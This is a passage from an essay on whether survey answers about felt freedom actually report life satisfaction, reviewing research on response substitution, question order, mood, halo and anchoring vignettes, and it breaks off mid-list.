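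In the second experiment, participants judged the quality of a snack bar from pictures. The maker was either a clearly moral company or an immoral one. Participants who could not add comments let their opinion of the company affect their rating of the bar, and the effect was stronger among those who said a company's morals mattered to them when they shopped.

In the third experiment, an imaginary restaurant had excellent food and service, but the questionnaire covered only its new décor and lighting. Some participants knew they could comment freely at the end. Among participants who thought their rating of the décor might convey their opinion of the restaurant, those who didn't expect to comment rated the décor higher.

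The restaurant result is better evidence of a deliberate message than the fondue result. Once participants have called Anne wasteful, they may take "intelligence" to mean her intelligence apart from the fondue set, which would change their answer even if they had no wish to vent. In the restaurant study, the promise of a comment box lowered people's ratings of the décor by giving them another place to praise the food. The promise doesn't change what "décor" means or bring anything new to mind about it.

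In 2017, several women accused Roy Moore, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Alabama, of sexual misconduct against them when they were minors. A polling firm asked 575 registered voters in the state whether the allegations made them more or less likely to support him. Graham and Coppock (2021) recount in *Asking About Attitude Change* that 29% said "more likely", 38% "less likely" and 33% "no difference". Among evangelical Christians, "more likely" outnumbered "less likely", which appalled many commentators. But these voters probably meant that they supported Moore anyway, and used a question about a change in their opinion to state the opinion itself.

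Graham and Coppock found nearly 200 questions of this type in American polls from 2017 and 2018, and tested the explanation in surveys of 417 and 1,074 people. Participants read some news and said whether it had changed their view, but a random share could first state their view. Those participants were ten percentage points less likely to report any change. The drop was 14 points among Democrats and 8 among Republicans, but only 2 among independents, perhaps because they had less they wanted to say.

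One of the news items concerned Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while 57% of Republicans reported no change. To measure the accusation's effect, Graham and Coppock showed it to a random half of another group and asked everyone in that group how likely they were to support Cornish on a scale from 1 to 7. Although Democrats had been more likely to report a change, the accusation lowered support by two points among Republicans and had no measurable effect among Democrats, who presumably had little support to withdraw.

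Their alternative, the counterfactual format, asks respondents for their present opinion, then asks them to imagine that they had never heard the news and say how they would have answered. The difference between the two answers is the change they believe took place. For Cornish, this gave a loss of about one point among Republicans and half a point among Democrats, which is inaccurate but correctly shows the larger loss among Republicans. Across ten news items and two parties, the usual question gave a change in the opposite direction to the experiment in 12 of 20 comparisons, and the counterfactual format did so in 3. People still guess wrongly about what they would have thought, so Graham and Coppock treat the result as a measure of how respondents believe their opinions changed.

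The experiment doesn't show whether respondents knew they were answering a different question. A Democrat might have deliberately used the question to condemn Cornish. Or she might have reported how much she disliked him without noticing the switch, because that was much easier to judge than how much her dislike had changed. This would be attribute substitution. Asking for her opinion of him first could help in either case, since it would let her express that opinion and make the difference between the two questions obvious.

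A Greek who thinks politicians have ruined the country might tell Gallup he is dissatisfied with his freedom, even though he chooses his own work, friends and town. This is less likely in a long survey with many questions about the government, but only if he knows those questions are coming.

### Does the previous question change the answer?

Researchers can make something come to mind more easily by asking about it first. Strack and colleagues did this in two experiments, each with 180 University of Illinois students. All students rated their happiness with life in general from 1 to 11. In the first experiment they also rated how happy they were with their dating, and in the second they wrote down how many dates they normally had in a month. A third of the students answered the general question first, and a third answered the dating question first. The rest also answered the dating question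 first, but after an introduction that presented the questions as being about two areas of life that may matter for wellbeing.

| Correlation with happiness in general | General question first | Dating question first | Dating first, with joint introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness with dating | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Number of dates a month | −0.12 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

Students who had been on more dates were much more likely to say they were happy if they had just counted their dates, but there was no clear connection if they rated their happiness first. According to the attribute substitution account, thinking about dates gave students a strong feeling about their love lives, and they reported this feeling when they were next asked about life in general. The groups were small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. For the 60 students who counted their dates first, the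 correlation of 0.66 has a margin of error from roughly 0.49 to 0.78, well above any plausible correlation among those who answered in the other order.

Strack and colleagues explained the introduction's effect using the rules of ordinary conversation. If someone asks "How is your wife?" and then "And how is your family?", the listener answers the second question by talking about the children, because the first answer already covered the wife. Students who saw the two questions as a pair similarly took "life in general" to mean the parts of their lives that the first question hadn't covered.

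This might explain why older surveys had disagreed. In one American survey, 52.4% of married people said they were "very happy" when the question about general happiness came first, but only 38.1% did when it came just after a question about their marriage, although most of them called their marriage very happy. They may have left their marriage out of the general answer because they had just rated it. Other surveys had found that people gave happier answers after a question about their marriage than after one about their finances. The explanation fits both results, but because it allows an effect in either direction, it is difficult to refute unless researchers predict the direction beforehand.

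A third experiment is closer to the problem of freedom and satisfaction because it used two ideas that people easily confuse. Forty students at the University of Mannheim rated both their happiness and their satisfaction with life. The ratings correlated at 0.91 when the questions came without an introduction, and at 0.59 after an introduction that called them two aspects of wellbeing. People seem able to separate similar ideas when prompted. With twenty students in each group, though, the true correlation after the introduction could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

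In all three experiments, the introduction and the question order changed the correlations but not the averages, probably because students with good love lives raised their answers about as much as students with bad love lives lowered theirs. The same could happen with freedom. In the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, interviewers ask about happiness, then health, then freedom, and then satisfaction with life. If respondents are still thinking about their happiness when they reach the freedom question, the order could strengthen the link between freedom and happiness across individuals without changing a country's average much. That would matter more to an economist explaining happiness than to a journalist ranking countries.

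### Mood, weather and the failed replications

Mood might affect people's answers in the same way as a previous question. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore tested this in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983). In the first of two experiments, 61 undergraduates described a recent happy or sad event from their lives in vivid detail, which put them in a good or bad mood, and then rated their happiness and satisfaction with life. In the second, much more famous experiment, an assistant telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days. People reported being more satisfied with their lives on sunny days, but only if the assistant hadn't drawn their attention to the weather. Schwarz and Clore inferred that people treat their mood as information about their lives, but stop doing so once they notice that rain might have caused it.

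Later researchers looked for the weather effect in far larger samples. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, describes an Australian study with 90,000 observations, which found that weather had practically zero effect on life satisfaction, and an American study with a million respondents, which found no effect from unusually sunny or cloudy days. The size of the original effect is also hard to believe. Simonsohn points out that, at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, it is larger than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people whose spouse died.

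Schwarz objected that the study was about how people interpret their moods, not about weather, and that the replications didn't measure mood. Simonsohn accepts that the theory may still be right. Weather affects mood so little that it may be a bad way to test the theory.

A better test changes people's moods directly. In *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements*, the researchers succeeded in putting most participants in a good or bad mood, then asked about their working conditions, health and personality. Their answers hardly changed. Mood may have affected answers to a few questions, including those on job satisfaction and having too much to do, but the researchers ran so many tests that chance could have produced these results. They also caution that the finding may hold only for neutrally worded questions. If so, mood would be more likely to affect answers to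 Gallup's question about being satisfied than to the World Values Survey's question about an amount.

The effect of question order has also been hard to replicate. In 2005, Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi pooled the available studies and found that other researchers had obtained much weaker effects than Strack and Schwarz, often too weak to tell from chance. In Many Labs 2, published in 2018, dozens of laboratories repeated well-known psychology experiments, including a later one by Schwarz and Strack on satisfaction with one's relationship and with life. More than 7,000 people took part in that experiment, and their two answers were slightly less closely related, rather than more, when the relationship question came first.

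The strong claim that people have no settled view of their lives, and make one up from whatever is on their minds, looks wrong. Ratings of wellbeing are fairly stable over time, as *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* observes, and they wouldn't be if passing thoughts determined them. The weaker claim that earlier questions sometimes change answers still stands, though the effect is unlikely to be as large as the one with the Illinois students. Response substitution also has better support, since Graham and Coppock found it across several topics and in two separate surveys.

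The failed replications only slightly weaken the idea that people report satisfaction when asked about freedom. They count against the influence of temporary things, such as the weather or the previous question, and satisfaction with life is not temporary. If the nurse has been contented for ten years and bases her answer on that contentment whenever a survey asks about her freedom, she will say 8 whatever the weather or the previous question. Her answers would be very reliable but would still be about her satisfaction instead of her freedom. And if people have a settled view of how satisfied they are, they can recall it more easily.

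### The argument applied to freedom

None of these experiments used a survey question about how free the respondent feels. The case that attribute substitution affects such questions therefore has to borrow most of its evidence from other subjects. It has four premises:

1. People find it hard to assess in a few seconds how free they feel.
2. How satisfied they are with life comes to mind easily.
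3. Felt freedom and satisfaction are related, so one seems a reasonable guide to the other.
4. Nothing in the interview makes people notice the switch and correct it.
5. So some people who mean to report felt freedom report satisfaction.

The first premise is based on reasoning about the task rather than on data, and some people do have an answer ready. A man who left prison last month or a woman who has just escaped a violent marriage may know exactly how free they feel, perhaps better than they know how satisfied they are. The premise is most plausible for people who have had no particular reason to think about their freedom, and they may well be the majority.

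The second premise has direct support, though it comes from research on wellbeing. People's ratings of their wellbeing are stable, which suggests that they have something settled to draw on. Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, considers self-report a natural way to measure wellbeing because wellbeing is by definition how people evaluate their own lives, but insists that researchers still have to test the measures. However, the argument depends on satisfaction coming to mind more easily than felt freedom, and none of the evidence so far compares the two.

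The third premise is the safest, since answers about freedom and satisfaction tend to go together. Ferreira and colleagues' hospital study is the closest thing to a direct observation of substitution in judgements of freedom. About four in ten participants said that the man with the better hospital was freer, although neither man had a choice. But Sen's view of freedom could also explain that answer.

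The evidence for the fourth premise is mixed. In the World Values Survey, the question about life satisfaction comes just after the one about freedom, so it can't help respondents distinguish the two when they answer about freedom. The Mannheim students seem to have separated happiness from satisfaction after an introduction distinguished them, which suggests that people don't always do so unprompted. But the freedom question contains the words "freedom", "choice" and "control", and some respondents will surely take them literally. In the hospital study, most participants could tell a freer plan from a better one, but they saw both questions together.

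Even if all four premises are true, they don't show how many respondents report satisfaction in place of felt freedom, and the size of the error depends on that number. Two countries could have the same average felt freedom, 6 out of 10, but an average life satisfaction of 5 in one and 8 in the other. If 5% of respondents in each country report satisfaction instead, the measured averages for freedom will differ by 0.15, which hardly anyone would notice. If 30% do, they will differ by 0.9, as much as the real averages for Iran and Japan do.

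## Whether the answers follow freedom or satisfaction

Researchers can't directly observe a respondent answering a different question from the one asked, so they look for signs of it in large sets of answers. If many people report how satisfied they are when asked how free they feel, answers about freedom should rise and fall with life satisfaction. They do, but how closely depends on the question and on whether researchers compare people, countries, or the same country at different times.

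### How closely the answers go together

Berggren and Bjørnskov (2022) report in *Does legal freedom satisfy?* that Verme analyzed the World Values Survey and found that people's ratings of their freedom of choice and control predicted life satisfaction better than anything else he tested, including income, health, marriage, employment and religion.

That would be a remarkable fact about freedom if the rating measured only freedom, but the comparison somewhat favours the freedom rating over the other predictors. Being married or having a job is a fact about one part of a person's life, while the freedom question asks how much say someone has had in their life as a whole. The life satisfaction question also asks for a general judgement, and both use a ten-step scale. Two general judgements on the same scale tend to correlate more strongly than a general judgement and a single fact such as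 marital status.

The link also isn't universal. Particle.news' *Global Study Finds Autonomy Tied to Happiness Worldwide* summarises an analysis by Aalto University, in Finland, of nearly 100,000 World Values Survey responses. People who reported more autonomy were happier in almost every country, but not in Nigeria or Lebanon, and in Iraq autonomy had no significant link with life satisfaction. The link was stronger in rich countries, and national wealth accounted for about a third of the differences in its strength. If "autonomy" here means the survey's ten-point freedom question, which seems likely, the Iraqi result is evidence against the view that respondents everywhere report satisfaction instead of freedom, because their answers should then have been linked to life satisfaction in Iraq too.

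Changes over time are a harder test, because they remove whatever is permanently different about each country. Inglehart and his co-authors published such a comparison in 2008, using World Values Survey data at least ten years apart. The World Database of Happiness lists the results for 41 countries. When a country's average for freedom rose by one point, its average life satisfaction tended to rise by 0.48 points, or by 0.33 after the researchers allowed for changes in income, democracy, religiosity, national pride and tolerance. Happiness, which the survey measures in four steps, rose by only 0.07, and by an undetectable 0.04 after the same adjustments. (These figures appear to be slopes, in points on each scale, so they can't be compared directly with correlations.)

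The shorter scale explains part of the difference. Stretching its four steps to the length of ten would turn 0.07 into about 0.21, still less than half of 0.48. Freedom may go with satisfaction so much more than with happiness because people care about freedom when they judge their lives, even if it doesn't make them more cheerful. Or the two ten-step questions may move together because people became more willing to choose high numbers on both.

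For Gallup's question, the best-known national figures come from the psychologists Ed Diener and Louis Tay, who used more than 1.2 million interviews from 164 countries between 2005 and 2013. According to the World Database of Happiness, the share of people in a country who were satisfied with their freedom correlated at 0.53 with the country's average life rating on Gallup's ladder. With household income held constant, the correlation fell to 0.29. Changes in the two measures between 2006 and 2013 correlated at only 0.13.

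The drop to 0.29 is difficult to interpret. Rich countries may do well on both measures because their people are generally content, in which case holding income constant removes the effect of that contentment. But money also gives people more options, so the adjustment removes some real differences in freedom as well.

The correlation of 0.13 is mild evidence that Gallup's freedom answers do not mostly reflect life satisfaction. Chance could have lowered the correlation, since each country's percentage is uncertain by about three points and the change between two such percentages by about four. But the same people answer both questions. If they answered the freedom question by reporting their contentment, a sample with unusually many contented people would raise both figures together, and chance would add to the correlation. The 0.13 is also mild evidence against the hope that a gain in freedom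 soon makes a country happier.

The *World Happiness Report*, which ranks countries each year by their ladder averages, gives freedom a larger role. In the 2026 edition, according to Briefly's *World Report*, six variables together explain three-quarters of the variation in these averages across countries and time: income per head, social support, life expectancy, freedom to make life choices, corruption and generosity. "Explain" is meant statistically: the averages can be predicted fairly well from the variables. The freedom variable comes from answers to Gallup's own question. If those answers partly reflect satisfaction with life, the calculation partly uses satisfaction to predict satisfaction.

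Gallup recorded its largest gains in satisfaction with freedom in central and eastern Europe. Most of the 21 countries that have gained a point or more on the ladder since the late 2000s are also in that region, according to the World Happiness Report (2026). Real gains in freedom could have produced this pattern, but so could greater general contentment, so the geography of recent change doesn't help to decide between them.

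Studies that score freedom without asking the public have much less consistent results. Berggren and Bjørnskov review several. In one, countries with stronger civil rights had higher life satisfaction up to the early 1990s. Another found this only in rich countries, a third found no significant link between happiness and either political or personal freedom in the 1990s, and in a fourth the link disappeared once the researcher adjusted for income. Happiness seems to be linked more reliably to saying one is free than to having rights. This could be because the survey answers largely reflect satisfaction, or because rights on paper are a poor guide to how free people feel.

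### Why a correlation can't settle the matter

A small model shows what is missing. Let R be a person's answer to a question about felt freedom, T how free the person really feels, and S how satisfied they are with life. Put all three on the same footing by measuring them in standard deviations from the average, and suppose that

R = aT + bS + error

Here a is how strongly felt freedom affects the answer, b is how strongly satisfaction affects it, and the error is random noise. If everyone answers the question as asked, b is zero, but attribute substitution makes it positive.

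Felt freedom and satisfaction are themselves related, so suppose they correlate at 0.5. The answer's correlations are then

R with S = 0.5a + b

R with T = a + 0.5b

A survey gives researchers an estimate of the relationship between R and S. They want to know the relationship between R and T but can't calculate it, because they have one equation and two unknowns, a and b. The table gives three pairs of values for a and b that researchers could not distinguish using a survey of freedom and satisfaction.

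| What respondents do | a | b | R with S | R with T | R with a good outside sign of T | R with a poor outside sign of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report felt freedom | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Mix the two | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Report satisfaction | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The answer correlates with satisfaction at 0.40 in every row. In the top row, this is only because people who feel free also tend to be satisfied. In the bottom row, felt freedom has no influence on the answer, but the two still correlate at 0.20 because satisfied people tend to feel free.

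To tell the rows apart, researchers need a sign of felt freedom that doesn't come from the same question and is connected with satisfaction only through felt freedom. The good sign in the table correlates with T at 0.6, so it should correlate with the answers at 0.48 if people report felt freedom and at 0.12 if they report satisfaction. A survey of a few hundred people could detect that difference. The poor sign correlates with T at 0.1, so the last column is close to zero whichever people report, and a researcher who finds almost no link learns almost nothing about which it is.

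Countries' average answers to the World Values Survey question correlate at 0.29 with the Fraser Institute's index of freedom. If the index correlates with felt freedom at 0.6, that result fits the middle row, where the answers mix freedom and satisfaction. If the index correlates with felt freedom at only 0.36, the result fits the top row, where the answers faithfully report felt freedom. Which reading is right depends on how well the index tracks felt freedom, which nobody has measured separately.

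The model also does not specify why T and S are correlated. Freedom may make people satisfied, satisfied people may notice more of their options, or good health may contribute to both. Someone can therefore believe both that freedom strongly affects satisfaction and that substitution occurs.

### Do the answers follow legal freedom?

Berggren and Bjørnskov checked survey answers against the law, using seven scores from the Human Freedom Index, which mostly relies on assessments by national experts. The scores, each from 0 to 10, cover the rule of law, security and safety, movement, religion, assembly and association, expression, and identity and relationships. The researchers compared each score with the share of people who told Gallup they were satisfied with their freedom, in up to 133 countries from 2008 to 2018. They adjusted for income per head, democracy, confidence in government, trade,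 government spending, region, year, and social trust, which is the share of people who say that most people can be trusted.

The satisfied share ranged from 26% in Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2009 to 98% in Uzbekistan in 2017. Legal freedom accounted for very little of this variation. Five of the seven scores had no detectable link with satisfaction. Freedom of assembly and freedom of identity had small positive links, but neither was detectable when the researchers added three measures of national culture, or when they removed all the adjustments. Taken at face value, the estimate for assembly implies that a country five points higher on the scale, which is half its length, would have about four percentage points more people satisfied with their freedom. The same estimates imply a similar difference for a country with twice the income per head.

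Confidence in the national government predicted satisfaction with freedom better than any legal score did. Where ten percentage points more people had confidence in the government, nearly three points more were satisfied with their freedom. Berggren and Bjørnskov take this to mean that fair and effective government helps people fulfil their ambitions, which is plausible. But both measures come from the same Gallup surveys, so response substitution by people who are fed up with politicians could produce the same link.

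Some links depended on conditions in the country. A stronger rule of law went with higher satisfaction in countries where more than about a third of people trust others (about 30 of the 133). The effect was twice as large at Nordic levels of trust as at Spain's. At Britain's level, a rule of law one standard deviation stronger went with satisfaction 0.22 standard deviations higher. Freedom of assembly had about three times as large an effect in democracies as in autocracies. Its effect was also larger in countries with incomes above roughly $5,400 per person, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

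These conditional results deserve some caution. Of the 21 combinations of seven scores and three conditions, three passed the usual significance test, not many more than the one or so that chance alone would produce. The conditions also overlap, because rich countries tend to be democratic and trusting, and Berggren and Bjørnskov suggest that some broad aspect of modernity may underlie all three. Because satisfaction with freedom changes slowly, they had to rely largely on comparing different countries, which could not establish causation.

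The study gives only limited support to the idea that people report their satisfaction when asked about their freedom. It shows that Gallup's answers don't follow legal freedom closely, but it doesn't test whether they follow life satisfaction instead, because life satisfaction isn't in the analysis. The two adjustments that mattered, income and confidence in government, are the kind of thing that predicts life satisfaction in other research, so the answers about freedom resemble answers about life in general. That is suggestive at best, since money and decent officials also increase what people can do.

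The rival reading starts from the gap between having a legal right and feeling free, for which Berggren and Bjørnskov give several possible reasons. People with rights but no money may be frustrated. People may also dislike how their neighbours use the same rights. Some underestimate how much the law allows them, while others overestimate it and blame freedom when their plans fail. A right may also matter a great deal to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. If a country lets gay couples marry, the change could transform the lives of perhaps one person in thirty but would barely show up in a sample of 1,000.

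Gallup's wording further separates the answers from legal freedom, because people who live under good laws may also want more freedom. A weak link between the two is therefore unsurprising on any theory. In the table's terms, legal freedom looks like a poor sign, at least for this question.

Waterschoot and Ryan (2026), in *The Impact of Democracy on People’s Well-Being through Enhanced Autonomy*, distinguish standard indices of democracy from people's perception that they live in one, and propose that democracy improves wellbeing partly by meeting a psychological need for autonomy. Perceived democracy is presumably a better guide to felt freedom than an index is, because it is closer to people's experience. But it is also reported by the same respondents, and a contented person may rate their country's democracy as generously as everything else.

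### Halo, and how researchers allow for it

Generosity of that kind is called halo, a general tendency to rate everything about oneself favourably or unfavourably. It differs from attribute substitution because neither rating is the source of the other, and a third thing pushes both up or down. The model needs another term:

R = aT + bS + hH + error

H is the person's halo, and h is how strongly it affects the answer. Halo also affects the life satisfaction rating. If it correlates at 0.5 with each rating, the two ratings will correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even among people whose freedom and satisfaction are unrelated.

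*Beyond Hedonism* (Schimmack, 2022) shows how broad this tendency can be. More than 9,000 students in 48 countries rated their satisfaction with 18 things, from themselves to their textbooks. Students who rated one thing highly tended to rate the others highly too. A model in which one general tendency shifts all the ratings fitted the data well, and only satisfaction with money needed an exception, because the tendency affected it less. The general tendency also predicted a student's life satisfaction better than the balance of their pleasant and unpleasant feelings did.

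Schimmack could not tell whether the tendency came from personality or from a habit of choosing high numbers. Some people may really be more satisfied with everything, including the textbooks. Students in East Asia showed it much less than students elsewhere, and students in Latin America much more. The analysis was not about freedom, but if ratings of freedom carry the same tendency, it would push Japan's average down and Mexico's up without anyone in either country feeling more or less free. Averaging over a whole country removes individual differences in the tendency, but not a difference that most of the country shares.

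In a 2026 study in *The Journal of Positive Psychology*, Schimmack and the psychologist Jason Payne tested whether a sense of freedom is linked to life satisfaction after controlling for halo. According to the University of Toronto Mississauga's *The secret to satisfaction?*, they asked more than 1,200 adults in Canada and the United Kingdom about the past four weeks. The questions covered how satisfied participants had been with life, how often they had felt good or bad, and how far they had met three psychological needs: relatedness (feeling close to others), competence (feeling capable) and autonomy (feeling self-directed).

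All three needs correlated with life satisfaction. Relatedness and competence seemed to matter only because they correlated with feeling good, but people who felt more autonomous were more satisfied with their lives than their emotions alone would predict. An unsigned summary of the study, *Why Autonomy Is Needed to Truly Live a Fulfilled Life?*, reports that the data came from two samples of 496 and 749 people, and that Payne and Schimmack adjusted for halo, personality and careless respondents who give every question the same answer. The autonomy result held in both samples, with and without these adjustments. Competence had a small link to life satisfaction beyond emotions, but only in the larger sample.

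This is good evidence that halo doesn't produce the whole link between feeling free and being satisfied. Testing three needs makes the case stronger than testing one would, because a cheerful person should rate their friendships and abilities as generously as their autonomy. If the adjustment had failed to remove halo, its effect should have appeared in all three.

The study is weaker evidence against attribute substitution. Payne and Schimmack held people's emotions constant, which deals with respondents who answer from their mood. But a person could answer the questions about autonomy from a settled view that life is going well, and this would produce what they found, a link between autonomy and life satisfaction that emotions don't explain. That leaves unexplained why the same person didn't answer the questions about competence and relatedness in the same way. One possible explanation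 is that people know whether they have friends but find it harder to judge whether they are self-directed, and substitution is most likely when the judgement is hard. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the simpler reading is that autonomy matters to people.

Payne told Simon Fraser University (2026) that when people evaluate their lives, they seem to ask themselves "am I free?" as well as whether they feel good. On this view, freedom is part of how people judge their satisfaction, so the two should correlate. The data come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether autonomy makes people satisfied or satisfied people see themselves as autonomous. The respondents also all came from two rich, English-speaking countries, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, according to ScienceAlert's *The Secret to Happiness Isn't Money, It's Freedom, Study Suggests*. Autonomy in the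 past month is also narrower than the freedom and control over a whole life covered by the World Values Survey, so accurate answers about one don't guarantee accurate answers about the other.

Asking people about single moments avoids part of the problem. Kukita, Nakamura and Csikszentmihalyi (2022) used experience sampling, in which people report what they are doing and how they feel at intervals during ordinary days. Autonomy at a given moment predicted how good people felt then, even with their overall life satisfaction held constant. Whether they were working, studying, playing or resting made no significant difference once the analysis included autonomy. Engagement and a sense of meaning rose as autonomy increased from none to moderate, then levelled off at higher autonomy, while feelings kept improving.

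Because Kukita and colleagues held life satisfaction constant, contented people can't have created the result by rating every moment highly. Passing moods still could have, since someone enjoying an afternoon may be readier to say they chose it. But experiments that directly changed people's moods had little effect on their answers to neutrally worded questions, so this is less of a worry. Of the evidence on autonomy, Kukita and colleagues' result comes closest to showing that people can report felt freedom without considering how their lives are going. However, a question about this afternoon is far easier to answer than one about a whole life, so the result may be little help in interpreting the nurse's 8.

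A more demanding way to deal with halo is to also ask someone who knows the respondent. Schimmack (2024) did this for personality and life satisfaction, combining self-ratings with informant ratings in five datasets. An informant's ratings may also be affected by halo, but not by the respondent's own. If a sister's rating of how free her brother feels agreed more closely with his answer about freedom than with his answer about satisfaction, that would be evidence that he had answered the question about freedom.

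### Does overall satisfaction colour judgements of single areas?

Substitution can happen only if people's view of their lives in general can affect a more specific judgement. Researchers who study life satisfaction have argued for decades about whether it affects how satisfied people are with their health, work and money. The bottom-up view is that satisfaction with these parts of life makes people satisfied with life as a whole, while the top-down view is that the influence runs the other way.

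Following the same people over time should help separate cause from effect, since a cause has to come first. *The Relationship Between Global and Domain‐Specific Evaluations of Life Satisfaction* (Prati, 2025) used data on 25,181 people from a Swiss survey that interviews the same households every year. They rated their satisfaction with life overall, and with their health, job, finances, personal relationships and free time, from 0 to 10.

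Prati found that satisfaction with life and satisfaction with particular areas of it influence each other. A person one point more satisfied with life was 0.38 points more satisfied with their finances a year later, 0.25 points more satisfied with their health, and 0.21 points more satisfied with their job and with their relationships. They were 0.14 points more satisfied with their free time, the area closest to freedom. In the opposite direction, a person one point more satisfied with their finances was 0.09 points more satisfied with life a year later, and the other areas had effects between 0.02 and 0.10.

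The top-down and bottom-up estimates aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that the top-down effect is several times stronger. Life satisfaction was an average of five questions, so it varies less from person to person, and a one-point difference in it means more. The top-down estimates also don't adjust for how satisfied people already were with the area in question, so someone who has been happy with both life and money since 2011 contributes to the 0.38. Prati's other method, which separates lasting differences between people from changes within each person, found almost equal effects in the two directions, at 0.69 and 0.70.

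A larger body of data makes even that result doubtful. *Life satisfaction and domain satisfaction* (2026) combines 98 samples with 252,647 participants and covers seven areas of life. Overall life satisfaction and satisfaction with particular areas were both very stable, and they correlated moderately to strongly. But whether one appeared to influence the other later depended on the statistical model, and the pattern changed once the researchers controlled for stable differences between people. They suggest looking for other explanations, such as genes and dispositions.

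A lasting disposition is close to what Schimmack found in the students' ratings, so this literature favours halo (or personality) over a continuing influence of life satisfaction on everything else. It doesn't refute the top-down view, because most of these studies look for effects over years, while attribute substitution happens in seconds. If a woman's general contentment decides her answer about her job every time someone asks, it affects each interview but produces no delayed effect to detect a year later. In the data, it would look like a stable difference between her and a gloomier colleague.

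Even a clear top-down effect would not prove that contentment distorts answers, because contented people may look after their health, get on better with their bosses and end up with more to be satisfied with. Prati similarly argues that effects spread over years can't come only from how people combine judgements in their heads. A woman satisfied with her life might also have the confidence to ask for different shifts, get them, and be freer.

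### When governments took freedom away

An abrupt change in freedom could show whether survey answers follow freedom or satisfaction in a way that a slow comparison between countries can't. In the spring of 2020, governments responding to Covid-19 stopped people from travelling, meeting, opening shops and, in some places, leaving home. *At freedom's edge*, an article about belief in free will during the pandemic, cites British people frustrated by how little say they had over their social lives, and American employees who experienced stay-at-home rules as a threat to their autonomy.

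Windsteiger, Ahlheim and Konrad (2021), in *Curtailment of Civil Liberties and Subjective Life Satisfaction*, surveyed 4,000 people in Germany online between 10 and 20 April 2020, several weeks into the restrictions. Respondents rated their current life satisfaction from 1 to 10, then their satisfaction at the start of the year as they remembered it. Among those who received no information about the virus, the average current rating was 1.1 points lower than the remembered one. Illness, fear, boredom and lost income could all have contributed to this large drop.

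To isolate the effect of lost freedom, the researchers used 14 questions to measure reactance, a person's general aversion to rules and restrictions. They also randomly assigned respondents to three groups. One group read nothing about how deadly the virus was, another read the average death rate in the Chinese outbreak, and the third read the death rates for each age group. Everyone faced the same restrictions, so any difference between the groups has to come from what they had just read.

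Among people who read nothing, those with high reactance lost only slightly more satisfaction than others, and the difference could have been due to chance. Among people who saw the death rates by age, each standard deviation of reactance was associated with a further loss of 0.32 points. Windsteiger and colleagues conclude that people who dislike restrictions suffered more from the lockdown when they learned that the virus was less dangerous than they had thought. This suggests that a curfew lowers satisfaction more when people think it is unnecessary.

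This is evidence that restricting people's freedom really does lower their satisfaction, and it is better evidence than any comparison of national averages. But as in the Roy Moore poll, some people may answer in protest. A man who hates the lockdown and has just read that it mainly protects people older than he is may give a low rating even though reading this didn't make him less satisfied. The study also didn't use a freedom question as its outcome, so it can't show whether answers to one would have followed the restrictions or the drop in satisfaction.

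In Spain, the rules differed between regions. *Are Spaniards Happier When the Bars Are Open?* reports that people were more satisfied with life where bars and restaurants could open, whatever their personal characteristics. Freedom may be part of the reason, but the article's explanation is that people could meet their friends. Regions with open bars offered more pleasure as well as more freedom, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freedom.

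In Gallup's worldwide figures, the median share of people satisfied with their freedom stayed near 80% from 2017 onwards, even while governments were confining people to their homes. A measure that closely followed option freedom should have dipped. People who answered the question as asked might still have said "satisfied" if they thought the rules were justified and temporary, or if they took "what you do with your life" to mean careers and marriages rather than trips to the shops. Gallup may also have interviewed in many countries while the rules were relaxed. Still, the steady figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that these answers track yearly changes in what people are able to do.

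A more serious problem with using lockdowns as a test is that they reduced freedom and satisfaction together, at least in Germany, so a freedom rating that followed either one would have fallen. An event that moved the two in opposite directions would be far more useful. For example, a woman who leaves a comfortable life with a controlling husband to live alone in a small flat may be freer but, for the first year, less satisfied with her life. A rise in her freedom rating that year would be strong evidence that she wasn't reporting satisfaction, and a fall would be strong evidence that she was.

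## Different standards and guarded answers

Even if the woman who left her controlling husband and a stranger both judge their freedom without confusing it with anything else, their 7s might not mean the same thing. The woman might consider a small flat of her own a great deal of freedom, while the stranger saves high numbers for people with money and no obligations. Survey researchers would call this a scale-use difference, because two people in the same situation choose different numbers. Or the stranger might privately think 3 but say 7 because her brother-in-law is listening from the next room, which would make hers a guarded answer.

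### Same answer, different standards

Kerala has the highest literacy and longest life expectancy of any Indian state, but its people report the most illness, while people in Bihar, which has poor hospitals and low life expectancy, report the least. Americans report even more of the same diseases than Keralans do. People who see doctors regularly presumably learn to count more things as illness. A government that relied on these answers would move money from Bihar to Kerala. Sen drew attention to this pattern in 2002, and *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes him to show how badly self-ratings can mislead.

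King and colleagues proposed asking respondents to also rate a few invented people on the same scale they use for themselves. The short descriptions of these people are called anchoring vignettes. Every respondent reads the same descriptions, so if two groups rate the invented people differently, the groups are probably using the scale differently.

In June 2002, researchers tried this with 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 people in three Mexican ones. Respondents said how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, choosing from five answers between "no say at all" and "unlimited say". They then rated five invented people, none of whom has clean drinking water:

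- Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the problem and looks likely to win.
- Imelda and her neighbours are collecting signatures for a petition to every party before an election.
- Jane could vote for an opposition party that promises to help, but she thinks it would be futile because the government is certain to win.
- Toshiro's local leaders could do something, but they have said that industrial development matters more.
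- Moses can't vote, thinks nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence.

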